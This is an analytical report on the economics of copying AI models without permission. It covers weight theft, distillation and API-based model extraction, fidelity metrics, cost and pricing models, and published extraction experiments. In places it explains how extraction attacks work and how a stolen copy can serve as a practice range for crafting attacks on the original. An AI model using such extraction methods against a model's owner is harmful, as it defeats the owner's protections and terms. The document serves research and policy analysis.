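# The economics of copying AI models without permission

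## What it means to copy a model, and what the copier weighs

Copying an AI model without permission means obtaining the model itself, or a working imitation of it, against the will of the company or person that built it (the owner). The owner has usually spent heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The copier, called a cloner in this report, hopes to pay far less. The economic questions are whether cloners do pay less, what they get for their money and what the owner loses. These questions predate chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) duplicated small prediction models of the kind that companies rented out for a fee per query.

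### Weights, training, tokens and the API

Most AI models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these numbers. The developer shows the network an example and compares its output with the desired one, then an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Leading developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses, and the final weights contain everything it has learned.

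For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission on China publishes for lawmakers, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next token and adding it to the text. AI companies often charge by the number of tokens a customer uses.

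Some owners publish their weights for anyone to download. Others run the model on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers. Many APIs used to return the probability the model had assigned to each token as well. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers have restricted that output because it helps cloners. OpenAI likewise shows customers a summary of some models' step-by-step reasoning and withholds the full text. These choices affect the cost of copying, because a cloner can train on anything the API returns.

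### Two routes to a copy

One way to copy a model is to steal the files that hold its weights. In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) estimated that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, so smuggling them out is difficult but possible. A successful thief gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the training bill, and can modify the model or build on it. The thief still needs the architecture (the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into) and computers that can run the model.

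The other route, model extraction, usually doesn't involve taking the model's files. The cloner writes or collects a large set of questions, sends them through the API, stores the answers and trains a second model on the pairs. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the second the student. The student is trained as described above, with the teacher's answers as the desired outputs. If the API also returns probabilities, each answer carries more information. For example, when a teacher rates a picture 70% dog, 25% wolf and almost 0% teapot, the student learns that the picture resembles a wolf far more than a teapot, as well as that it is probably a dog. In some cases a cloner can calculate weights directly from the answers, without training a student. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered only one layer of commercial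 language models this way.

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's answers, and most of it is unobjectionable. Google distils its smaller, faster Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, Toner told the Senate, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) complains about rivals who distilled its model Claude, but still calls the method "widely used and legitimate". A September 2026 warning from three US security agencies does too, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

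Whether copying is forbidden depends on the owner's terms, and above all on the copier's purpose. OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit model extraction and, with some exceptions, using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, bar customers from training competing models and from reselling the service without approval. Two companies could therefore run the same program on the same answers, and only one of them would be in breach of its contract. For the same reason, a count of queries cannot by itself distinguish copying from ordinary use. A breach of contract may or may not also be unlawful in some other way.

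Toner distinguishes sharply between the two routes, writing that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own model, chiefly producing training data. That is right about today's large language models, though how close a student model can come to its teacher depends on how "close" is defined.

### Grades of copy

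The usual vocabulary comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). Here f is the owner's model, g is the copy, x is an input and y is the correct answer to it. P is probability over inputs drawn from a stated collection, such as a test set.

- **Accuracy** is P[g(x) = y], the share of inputs that the copy answers correctly.
- **Fidelity** is P[g(x) = f(x)], the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.
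- **Functional equivalence** means that g(x) = f(x) for every possible x, including inputs nobody would normally send.
- **Identical weights** means that g has the same architecture as f and the same number at every connection.

Suppose a model sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets the last two wrong. A cloner makes two copies of it.

| Model | Photos 1–7 | Photo 8 | Photos 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
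|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | wrong | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Copy A | right | wrong | wrong | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Copy B | right | right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Copy B is better at the task than the original, and it is the less faithful copy for exactly that reason: it fails to repeat two mistakes. The conflict is general. When two models give the same answer they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only through inputs on which they disagree. Hence

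P[g(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1 − |P[g(x) = y] − P[f(x) = y]|

and a cloner who improves on the original's accuracy by ten percentage points gives up at least ten points of fidelity.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree with each other. If each gets eight of ten photographs right but they fail on different pairs, they agree on only six. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* They used several published methods to train copies of a small model on a larger open model's answers to 1,000 queries. Two of these students averaged 61.10% and 61.05% on six standard tests, but their fidelity to the larger model, the teacher, was 0.337 and 0.073. Because free-text answers hardly ever match word for word, fidelity here measured closeness of wording and sense, on a scale where identical texts score 1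 and unrelated ones about 0. The first student had trained on the teacher's full answers and the second on answers stripped down to the solution, so much of the gap probably reflects the form of the replies. The accuracy figures also do not show how much either student learned from the teacher, since the small model was already competent before the copying began.

Someone who sees only a model's answers cannot determine its exact weights, however many questions they ask, because countless sets of weights give the same answers. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. Which set the owner holds does not matter to a buyer or user, so "exact copy" here means either identical weights or functional equivalence.

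Even functional equivalence is hard to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width, because the interesting behaviour occurs on a tiny fraction of possible inputs, which the cloner has to find by chance. They also tested what training on answers can achieve under ideal conditions. They labelled a set of clothing pictures with an original model, then repeatedly trained student models on those labels, varying or fixing the random choices in training. Even when a student shared the original's starting weights and order of examples, the two agreed on only 93.7% of ordinary test pictures, 73.6% of pictures altered to cause errors and 65.7% of random noise images. Tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic were enough to make training produce a different model. These percentages come from one small classifier,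 but the cause is not specific to it. Because agreement depends so heavily on the inputs, a fidelity figure is of little use without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

Research papers also use other names for these ideas. In their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) list "substitute", "surrogate", "knockoff", "copycat" and "student" among the words for the copy, and warn that some authors write "extraction accuracy" when they mean fidelity.

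### Who copies, and which grade they need

In *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) divide cloners into those who want to use the copy, for whom accuracy matters, and those who want to study the original through it, for whom fidelity matters. They base this division on incentives, not on a survey of actual cloners, but it is a sensible starting point. Cloners who want to use the copy need to be divided further because they have different alternatives to copying.

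The simplest case is a user who wants to avoid fees. A firm that pays for every query may prefer to query the model for a while, train a student on the answers, and stop paying. The student only has to be accurate on the firm's own work, such as sorting customer complaints. Fidelity matters only if the firm has built other software that relies on the original model's particular behavior.

A rival developer wants to sell its own model. That model needs to be accurate across a broad range of tasks, preferably more accurate than the owner's, so the rival gains nothing by copying the original's mistakes. Often it wants particular abilities to add to a model it is building anyway. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies in February 2026, for example, concentrated on reasoning, coding and using software tools. Such a rival wants an improved clone, meaning a model built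 partly from the original and then made better, cheaper to run or better suited to the cloner's purpose.

Some businesses would pay for access to a model, but its owner will not sell to them. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A seller in that position may want a copy to offer its own customers. An accurate student model is enough if those customers only want good answers. But if they want the owner's model in particular, with the behaviour their software already relies on, only an exact copy will fully satisfy them, and for a large language model that in practice means stolen weights. Proxy services offer an alternative to copying by reselling access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. The seller's decision depends partly on what those services charge and how long their accounts stay open.

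Finally, an attacker may want a copy to practise on. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute, describes stolen models as "training ranges" on which to look for weaknesses before approaching the original. Someone trying to get junk mail past a filter can test thousands of messages on a private copy without alerting the filter's operator. A message that fools the copy will fool the original only if both make the same mistake, so a copy more accurate than the original would be less useful. The attacker needs fidelity on odd and hostile inputs, where copies trained on the original's answers match it least. Ideally, the copy would be functionally equivalent to the original.

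### The cloner's sum

For a cloner who works through the API, the cost of a copy is roughly

C = pT + S + A + E + qL

T is the number of tokens bought and p is the price of each, so pT is the cost of queries. S is the cost of the computing needed to train the student. A is the cost of access, including accounts, payment methods and resellers' margins. E is the cost of engineering, including salaries, writing the questions, discarding bad answers and testing the result. The last term is the expected penalty, where q is the chance of being caught and L is the resulting loss, such as a closed account, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. If the copier steals the weights instead, pT and S are zero, A is the cost of the break-in or of bribing an insider, and L is presumably much larger.

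The terms are not independent. More queries raise pT, and they also raise q, because heavy traffic is easier to notice. Jagielski and Papernot give both as reasons for a cloner to limit its queries. The costs also don't all grow together. Libon and colleagues point out that repeating an old query costs far less than devising a good new one, and they count the two separately. Their accounting treats everything the cloner does on its own computers, including training the student, as free. That is reasonable for testing an owner's defences, since the owner can ration queries but has no control over a cloner's computers. It would be misleading as an economic analysis, because it sets S and most of E to zero.

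S depends most on where the student starts. Liu and colleagues started with a finished model that anyone can download, so somebody else had already paid for most of the student's training. A company that trains its own base model and then distils still pays much of the usual development cost, and copying saves it only part of the rest.

What C should be compared with depends on the motive. For a rival developer the alternative is to build independently at cost D. If the copied model would be worth V to the rival, and the independently built one W, copying is the better choice when

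V − C > W − D

and worth doing at all only when V is greater than C. The familiar test, whether copying is cheaper than building, is the special case in which V and W are equal. They need not be: a cheap copy that trails the original can be a poor bargain, while an expensive one that overtakes it can be a good one.

D can mean either the final-run cost or the broader programme cost. The final-run cost is the price of the computing for the single training run that produced the released model. The programme cost also includes the experiments, failed runs, data and salaries that led up to that run. The difference can be large because, as Jagielski and colleagues observe, the search for the right design and settings often costs more than the final training. A cloner who avoids that search saves part of the programme cost, which a comparison with the final-run cost alone leaves out.

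The fee-avoider was never going to build a model, so D is irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues state the condition for this case: copying pays if extracting and training cost less than the query charges the user would otherwise have paid. Their condition leaves out the expense of running the copy. Let r be that expense per token and F the number of tokens the firm expects to need in future. Copying then pays when C + rF < pF, or, provided p is greater than r,

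F > C / (p − r)

A heavy user recovers the cost of copying a model sooner than a light one. When the owner's price falls to what the firm would spend on running its own copy, the firm can't recover that cost at any volume of use.

V depends on timing, because much of a copied model's value to a seller depends on the owner's lead time, the period for which the original stays ahead of anything a rival offers. Collecting answers and training a student use up some of that period. If other companies release equally good models in the meantime, the cloner has paid C for something customers can get elsewhere.

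## Economic theory: when an exact copy pays and when an improved one does

The seller of a copied model earns the difference between what customers pay for it and what it costs to run. What customers will pay depends on the alternatives, which include the original if its owner serves the same customers. The simplest economic model of this competition goes back to Joseph Bertrand in the nineteenth century. Each seller sets a price, and each customer picks the offer that leaves them best off after paying.

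### One original and five copies

In a simple example, 100 users each buy one unit of a model's service every quarter. A unit is worth 10 to a user and costs 2 to serve. The owner spent 2,400 building the model. As the only seller, the owner can charge 10 and keep 8 per user, earning 800 a quarter and recovering the 2,400 in three quarters.

A cloner then spends 200 on an exact copy and offers it at 9, and all 100 users switch to it. The owner cuts its price to 8, the cloner goes to 7, and so on, because slightly undercutting the other side wins the whole market, while matching its price wins only half. They stop close to 2, because any further cut would mean selling at a loss. Each side then earns almost nothing per user, so the cloner loses its 200 and the owner loses whatever part of the 2,400 it had not yet recovered.

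The low cost of the copy doesn't help the cloner, because both sellers have already spent their money and can't recover it by leaving the market. Both will therefore keep selling at any price above 2. A cloner who foresees this will stay out even if copying costs very little. An equally good model that a rival built independently would lower the price just as far.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models inside mobile apps, argues that competitors who adopt a leaked model at lower cost can charge less and so beat the vendor on price. The study leaves out that the vendor can match any price down to the cost of serving the model, although it then can't recover what it spent on development. The vendor may therefore keep many of its customers but lose nearly all of its profit.

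An improved clone does better than an exact copy. Once the owner has cut its price to 2, each user gains 8 from a model worth 10 to them. A clone worth 13 must offer at least the same gain, so it can charge up to 5, which is 3 above its cost. It then earns 300 a quarter, and the owner can't cut its price further without selling at a loss. If the improved clone cost 500 to make, it pays for itself within two quarters. A clone that only matches the original but costs 1 to serve can charge just under 2, earning about 1 per user, or 100 a quarter. It needs five quarters to recover the same 500.

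The rule behind these cases is short. Let u be what a unit is worth to a user and r what it costs to run, with primes for the clone. The clone's margin is then

(u′ − r′) − (u − r)

when that is positive. When it is negative the owner keeps the customers and earns the difference.

| Copy | Worth to user | Cost to serve | Worth minus cost | Who sells | Price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
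| Exact | 10 | 2 | 8 | either | 2 | 0 |
| Better | 13 | 2 | 11 | cloner | 5 | 3 |
| Equal, cheaper to serve | 10 | 1 | 9 | cloner | 2 | 1 |
| Slightly worse, much cheaper | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 | cloner | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clearly worse, cheaper | 8 | 1 | 7 | owner | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the copy sells nothing, but it reduces the owner's margin from 8 to 1 for as long as it is on offer.

All this assumes that a customer buys only one model. In *Markets for Models*, Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu (2025) let a buyer purchase several prediction models and average their answers. If each extra model helps less than the one before, every seller can charge what the buyer would lose without its model. A buyer with both the original and an exact copy would lose nothing by dropping either one, so by this formula neither earns anything. *Markets for Models* does not discuss copying. Its firms train on independent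 data, so averaging their models cancels some of the random error, and two firms using the same method can both make money. A student model whose mistakes differ from its teacher's could earn something in the same way. High fidelity, which an attacker needs, therefore lowers what a copy can earn when it is sold alongside the original.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with little computing power can make better use of it: inventing better methods and data, replicating the leaders' innovations, and training on rivals' outputs. Epoch argues that only invention gives the laboratory a chance of overtaking the leaders, though catching up by the other two methods makes it easier to get ahead later. On that view, the cloner in the example can reach 10 by copying but has to pay for its own research to reach 13.

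### Where an exact copy still pays

The argument that an exact copy is unprofitable assumes that the cloner sells to the owner's customers, that either seller could serve all of them, and that customers switch immediately to a lower price. An exact copy can be profitable when any of these assumptions fails.

A cloner who wants the model for private use has no customers to lose. With the owner charging 10 and running costs of 2, each unit that the cloner runs on its own copy saves 8, so a copy that cost 200 pays for itself after 25 units. The owner can prevent this by charging less. Solving the fee-avoider's break-even condition for the price shows that copying stops paying once the price is no higher than

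r + C/F

A customer who needs 50 units will copy unless the price is 2 + 200/50 = 6 or lower. The owner keeps this customer by charging 6, but its margin falls from 8 to 4. A customer who needs 400 units will copy unless the price is 2.5 or lower, which gives an owner one reason to offer its heaviest users a discount.

In a market that the owner doesn't serve, the cloner takes the owner's place. It can charge 10, keep 8 per unit, and recover its 200 after selling 25 units. This works only while no one else supplies a good model. A second cloner with the same model would start the price war again, and a freely downloadable model worth 7, with the same running cost of 2, would limit the cloner's price to 5. In general, cloning is profitable only if the copy's advantage over the best available alternative, multiplied by the number of units sold, exceeds C.

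Limited capacity also softens the price war. Suppose the owner has enough chips to serve 60 of the 100 users. The cloner can charge 10 to the other 40 and make 320 a quarter whatever the owner does. Cutting its price to win all 100 is better only if

100 × (price − 2) > 320

that is, if the price is above 5.2. The cloner has no reason to go lower, so the owner has none either, and both earn a profit on identical products. The cloner needs chips of its own, of course. If it can serve only 40 users, both sellers are full at a price of 10 and neither gains by cutting at all.

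Customers who are slow to switch have a similar effect. Suppose 80 of the owner's 100 users are under contract or won't compare prices this quarter, and the other 20 will. If the owner must charge everyone the same price, it can make 640 by charging 10 and keeping only the 80. Keeping all 100 is more profitable only if 100 × (price − 2) exceeds 640, so the owner won't go below 8.4. The cloner can charge slightly less than that, win the 20 and make about 128 a quarter, which repays its 200 in two quarters. An owner that can offer new customers a special price can prevent this, because it can compete for the 20 without charging the 80 less.

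*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) discusses both kinds of friction for AI. A business may build infrastructure around one provider's model, which makes leaving expensive. A provider may also have so little spare computing capacity that the cost of serving one more client rises sharply, so clients stay with their original provider.

Switching costs also change the comparison between exact and improved copies. A customer whose software relies on the original's behaviour might have to spend 4 per unit on adapting it to a different model. An improved copy worth 13 is then worth only 9 to that customer, who stays with the owner at a price of 2. An exact copy requires no adapting, but it still can't earn anything against an owner who matches its price. Where the owner doesn't sell or has no spare capacity, an exact copy may be worth more to the customer than a better model that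 behaves differently.

### Obsolescence

The example so far assumes that the owner's model does not improve. Suppose instead that the owner releases a new version each quarter, worth 1 more than the last. A clone that starts at 13 is then ahead by 3 in its first quarter, 2 in its second, 1 in its third and not at all after that. It earns 300 + 200 + 100 = 600, slightly more than its cost of 500. If the same clone launches one quarter later, it earns only 200 + 100 = 300 and loses money. An exact copy falls behind as soon as the owner releases its next version.

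For a clone with an initial lead of m, launched after a delay of d, against an owner who improves steadily at rate g, total earnings per user are approximately

(m − gd)² / 2g

provided the clone is still ahead at launch. The square makes delay expensive: a cloner who uses up half of the lead before launching loses three quarters of the earnings.

Obsolescence harms a private user much less. A copy that sorts customer complaints well today will sort similar complaints just as well next year. The user loses only the chance to switch to a better model or to buy the same quality for less.

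Purohit (1994), in *What Should You Do When Your Competitors Send in the Clones?*, studied the owner's side of this race for durable goods. A firm sells an old product in one period and a new one in the next, and must plan the new product to keep copycats out without ruining sales of the old one. In Purohit's model, the best response to a threat of clones is to innovate more. This result is probably stronger for AI services, because customers who rent access to a model keep nothing when the owner withdraws it. The owner can therefore retire its own old versions but not a copy, which goes on competing until a newer model makes it unattractive.

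The owner's investment also loses value over time, and it does so faster as rivals improve. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines the effect of models whose weights anyone can download. Over the period it covers, the gap in capability between the leading model and the best downloadable one fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. According to its calculations, this raised the market share of alternatives to proprietary models from 19% to 39% and roughly doubled the yearly competitive pressure on each proprietary model. Most developers of downloadable models publish them willingly, so these figures don't measure unauthorised copying, but a clone sold openly would put the same kind of pressure on the owner.

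### What imitation cost in older industries

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study to measure the cost of imitation. Mansfield later summarised it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They asked chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States about 48 new products. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these, and the innovating firms estimated the cost of imitating the other 14. The costs covered everything from applied research to building a plant and starting to market the product.

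Legal imitation cost on average about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how, the detailed technical experience that the innovator had gained from related products and that no patent disclosed. Patents raised the cost of imitating the patented products by a median of only 11% (about 30% for prescription drugs), and competitors still imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Competitors were more likely to enter within four years when imitation was cheap relative to innovation.

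These firms kept introducing new products although others could often copy them for two thirds of the cost or less. Mansfield's main explanation is that the firms expected to profit before the imitators had much effect. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) develop the same point in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart to learn how to make it. A follower has to notice that a product is worth copying, analyse it, then design, produce and market its own version. The innovator can recover its investment if this process is expensive or takes long enough.

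Samuelson and Scotchmer also describe what happens when neither protection works. By 1983 a new computer chip cost $40–50 million to develop. A cloner could buy the chip, peel off and photograph each layer, and make an identical one in three to six months for $50,000–100,000, at most 0.25% of the original cost. In 1984 Congress banned direct copies but allowed firms to study a rival's chip and use what they learned in an original design. This slowed followers down and gave them a reason to improve on the chip, since they had to make something different anyway. Samuelson and Scotchmer consider the rule economically sound, though they cite commentators who thought the industry had greatly exaggerated the piracy problem.

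Their explanation for the difference between industries is that much of the know-how behind a manufactured product stays in the factory when the product is sold, while a chip carries its design with it. An AI model can be in either position. When the model is offered through an API, the know-how stays with the owner, while stolen weights are more like the photographed chip. Mansfield's 65% is therefore a poor guide to copying by either route, especially theft.

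Samuelson and Scotchmer add that the threat of copying can reduce an innovator's profit even if nobody copies. An innovator may license its product to potential copiers on terms generous enough that copying without a license would not be profitable. The price cut from 10 to 6 in the private-use example has the same purpose. A count of detected copies would not include the profit lost in these ways.

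### When unpaid copying helps the owner

Copying can also raise an owner's profit. Conner and Rumelt (1991) showed this in *Software Piracy*, using a model of ordinary software. They assumed that a program becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it (a network effect), because users can save on the cost of learning it and adapting it to their needs. Pirates pay nothing but add to the number of users, so in some circumstances the firm earns more by leaving its program unprotected, even when piracy is widespread. Its price can also be lower.

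A variation on the earlier example shows the trade-off. Suppose a unit is worth 8 plus 0.02 for every user, so it is worth 10 when there are 100 users, all paying. The owner makes 8 on each, or 800. Now 100 people who would never have paid start using free copies, and 10 of the paying customers switch to copies too. With 200 users, a unit is worth 12, and the owner makes 10 on each of the remaining 90 customers, or 900. If 20 customers had switched, the owner would still have made 800, and if more had switched, it would have made less.

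Conner (1995), in *Obtaining Strategic Advantage from Being Imitated*, extended the idea to clones that a competitor sells. The innovator may gain if the network effect is strong and customers consider its product clearly better than the clone. The clone then brings in customers who wouldn't have paid for the original, and the larger user base makes the original more attractive to those who would.

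Both models apply to AI only if users of the copy make the original more useful to others. People who run a leaked copy of the owner's weights learn how to prompt that model, share their tips, and build tools that work with it. Users of a model distilled from the original may learn habits that don't carry over, so the benefit is weaker for less faithful copies. The condition about quality also matters, because a clone that becomes better than the original takes the customers whom Conner's innovator relies on to pay more.

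### Formal models of openness

Recent work on AI developers usually assumes that a model's owner decides how much to reveal. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an incumbent developer, a business that adapts the incumbent's model for its own product, and a new developer who arrives in the second of two periods. Openness makes the model cheaper for the business to adapt, but it also helps the new developer. The incumbent's advantage is that greater use of the product in the first period teaches the business more about the incumbent's model, which makes that model cheaper to adapt again. The paper calls this effect a data flywheel.

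Let η be the incumbent's openness in the first period, Q the quality of the business's product, w the licence fee, θ the revenue per unit of quality, and c a constant. Adapting the model costs cQ²/(1 + η), so the business maximises

(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η)

and chooses Q = (θ − w)(1 + η)/2c. In the second period openness divides the cost of adapting the newcomer's model by 1 + η. Experience divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of the flywheel. If both developers then charge the same fee and are equally open, the incumbent keeps its customer when kQ > η. Writing s for k(θ − w)/2c, that becomes

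s > η/(1 + η)

Suppose η = 1 means complete openness. If s is above 0.5, the incumbent can open completely and still keep its customer. If s is 0.4, it has to keep η below about 0.67, and if s is close to zero, it can reveal almost nothing without losing the customer.

This explains the pattern Xu and colleagues find. An incumbent with a weak flywheel opens up, charges a high fee and gives up the later market. One with a very strong flywheel also opens up, but charges a low fee to build experience faster. An incumbent whose flywheel is between these extremes restricts openness to slow the newcomer down, even though this reduces its current revenue. They also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that would otherwise charge a low fee charges a high one, and the business then invests less in its product.

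Unauthorised copying violates this model's assumption that whatever helps the newcomer also helps the incumbent's own customers. A cloner who trains on API answers gains knowledge without making the original any easier for customers to adapt, so the owner gets the disadvantage of openness without the benefit. The owner can still give less away, for instance by withholding token probabilities or full reasoning, but this may make the service worse for honest customers.

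*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does not include competitors. In it, a developer shares revenue with a specialist who improves its model, and gains some reputation from being open. As the model's starting performance rises, the developer generally prefers to close it, because a strong model earns enough from subscriptions without the specialist's improvements. If that is right, the models most worth copying will tend to be closed ones, which nobody has permission to copy.

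Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate a model of openness using data from Hugging Face, a website that hosts downloadable models. They find that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future benefits, which owners get by using what outside developers have learned to improve the next version. They infer the size of these future benefits from owners' choices, assuming those choices are rational, rather than observing it directly. If they are right about the mechanism, it is also one reason secret copying is worse for an owner than voluntary release, since the owner can't learn from a cloner who hides its work.

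### The dispute over free-riding

In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The economic argument behind the complaint is that copying can remove the incentive to build a model. In the worked example, the owner needs three quarters without a close rival to recover its 2,400. If it expects an exact copy after one quarter, it won't build the model, and there will be nothing to copy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, also argues that distillation helps Chinese developers follow more quickly because it produces training data on American computers, which leaves the developers' scarce chips free for other work (CNAS, 2026).

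The argument for allowing copies is that they widen access by lowering the price. Suppose 50 people value the service at 6 and go without it when the price is 10. If the price falls to 2, they gain 4 each, a new benefit of 200 a quarter. The original 100 users gain 800, but the owner loses the same amount. In this example, the total benefit is greatest if copies arrive as soon as the owner has recovered its costs, and no sooner. Both sides could accept that and still disagree about how long copies actually take to arrive.

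An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign affairs, argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If a ban did work, the article argues, it would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer. The article also contends that distillation explains less of Chinese models' performance than many people in Washington think, because their developers do serious engineering of their own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, likewise wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

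Bertin Martens weighs both arguments in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Developers have large fixed costs, but in a competitive market where models differ little in quality, they can't recover those costs by charging much more than it costs to run a model. If they can all learn from one another's models, innovation gets faster and users pay less. But developers may have less incentive to train new models, and the answers may eventually get worse as developers copy instead of learning anything new. Martens concludes that AI still needs some protection, but less than earlier technologies did, because it makes innovation cheaper. That is reasonable, although the brief doesn't estimate how much protection would be enough.

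*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates both the benefits and the drawbacks of downloadable models. It values the gain to the developers who use them at either 18% or 49% of annual spending on paid models, depending on a single estimate of how sensitive those developers are to price. But downloadable models also lower the paper's welfare ratio from 0.74 to 0.51, as the private return on a proprietary model drops further below the return to society.

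### Where AI departs from the textbook

Several of the pricing example's simplifications don't fit AI markets. Customers value models differently, so a weaker clone can find buyers who only need simple work done, and the owner can keep those who need the best model. The price per token also differs from the cost of getting a job done, since a clone that costs half as much per token but needs twice as many tokens saves its users no money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also covers Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, and finds that it had no clear economic advantage over competing leading models after allowing for its speed and the number of tokens it used.

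The same paper infers that switching costs are substantial from the fact that many users keep paying several times the price of open models. That is evidence against a simple price war, but it doesn't separate switching costs from other reasons to stay. Customers may also pay more for better answers or, as the paper notes, for a supplier they can hold to account. A seller of stolen weights would find it especially hard to offer that accountability.

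Owners don't always try to profit from the model itself. Martens notes that they may sell access below cost to gain market share, or bundle models with other products, as Microsoft does with office software. A copy of the model alone does less damage to such a business, since the customer is also paying for things the cloner doesn't have.

Xu and colleagues' flywheel is open to question too. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* doubts that user data will give AI laboratories the kind of lasting advantage Google had in search, partly because their lead in scale over open-weight models is much smaller than Google's was over its rivals, though it allows that coding may be an exception. This objection applies most directly to learning by the laboratory. In Xu and colleagues' model the customer learns, which could keep the customer loyal even if the owner never sees the data.

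A cloner also cannot freely choose how good its copy will be. Martens cites distillation research showing that, when the teacher is too far ahead of the student, a more capable teacher produces a worse student. The cost of an improved clone therefore depends on the model the cloner starts with, and a follower that is far behind may have to do more of its own training before copying helps much.

The effect on investment is the hardest to predict. In Purohit's model, the threat of clones makes a firm innovate more, while in the free-riding argument it makes a firm invest less. Both can be right, because an owner that still has enough time to recover its costs has a reason to release better models sooner, while one that doesn't has a reason to stop investing. Working out which case applies requires figures for the owner's lead time, its customers' willingness to switch and the cost of its next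 model.

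## Experiments on copying classifiers and recovering weights

Since 2016 researchers have measured the cost of copying models by copying some themselves, usually models they had trained for the purpose. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories and are cheap enough for a university group to train and copy many times. The results give good figures for the cost of queries, pT in the cloner's sum, but leave most of the other costs unmeasured, and researchers disagree about how large those are.

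### From ten cents to five hundred dollars

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, let customers upload data, train a model on the company's computers and query it. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for queries, and Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then copied them through the public interface.

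The simplest targets were logistic regressions. Such a model multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The services returned this probability to many decimal places. Anyone can convert it back into the total, so each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent equations determine the model. In local tests this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's price. A small neural network with 2,225 weights took 11,125 queries, about $5.60 at Google's price, to match the original on 99.96% of test cases. When the interface returned only the chosen category, copying took up to 100 times as many queries.

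Copying a logistic regression with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much data the owner used to train it. An owner who hopes to recover a large training bill through small fees per query is therefore at serious risk of failing, because any customer who needs more than d + 1 answers would save money by copying the model first.

This method works by solving equations, which is impractical for a large network. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, instead trained students to imitate much larger image classifiers. They built four originals, which recognised everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. The cloner then sent 60,000 pictures chosen at random from public collections. Only one or two of the 200 bird species were categories in those collections, yet the bird students reached 86–89% of the original's accuracy. Across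 all four tasks, students reached 81–96%.

They also copied a commercial service that describes faces. Services of this type charged $1–2 per 1,000 queries, and $30 of queries produced a student with 76–82% of the service's accuracy. They had no access to the company's test data, so they measured accuracy on pictures that the service had labelled and they had checked by hand. A copy with this accuracy might suit a user who wants to avoid fees on undemanding work, but it would be harder to sell in competition with the original.

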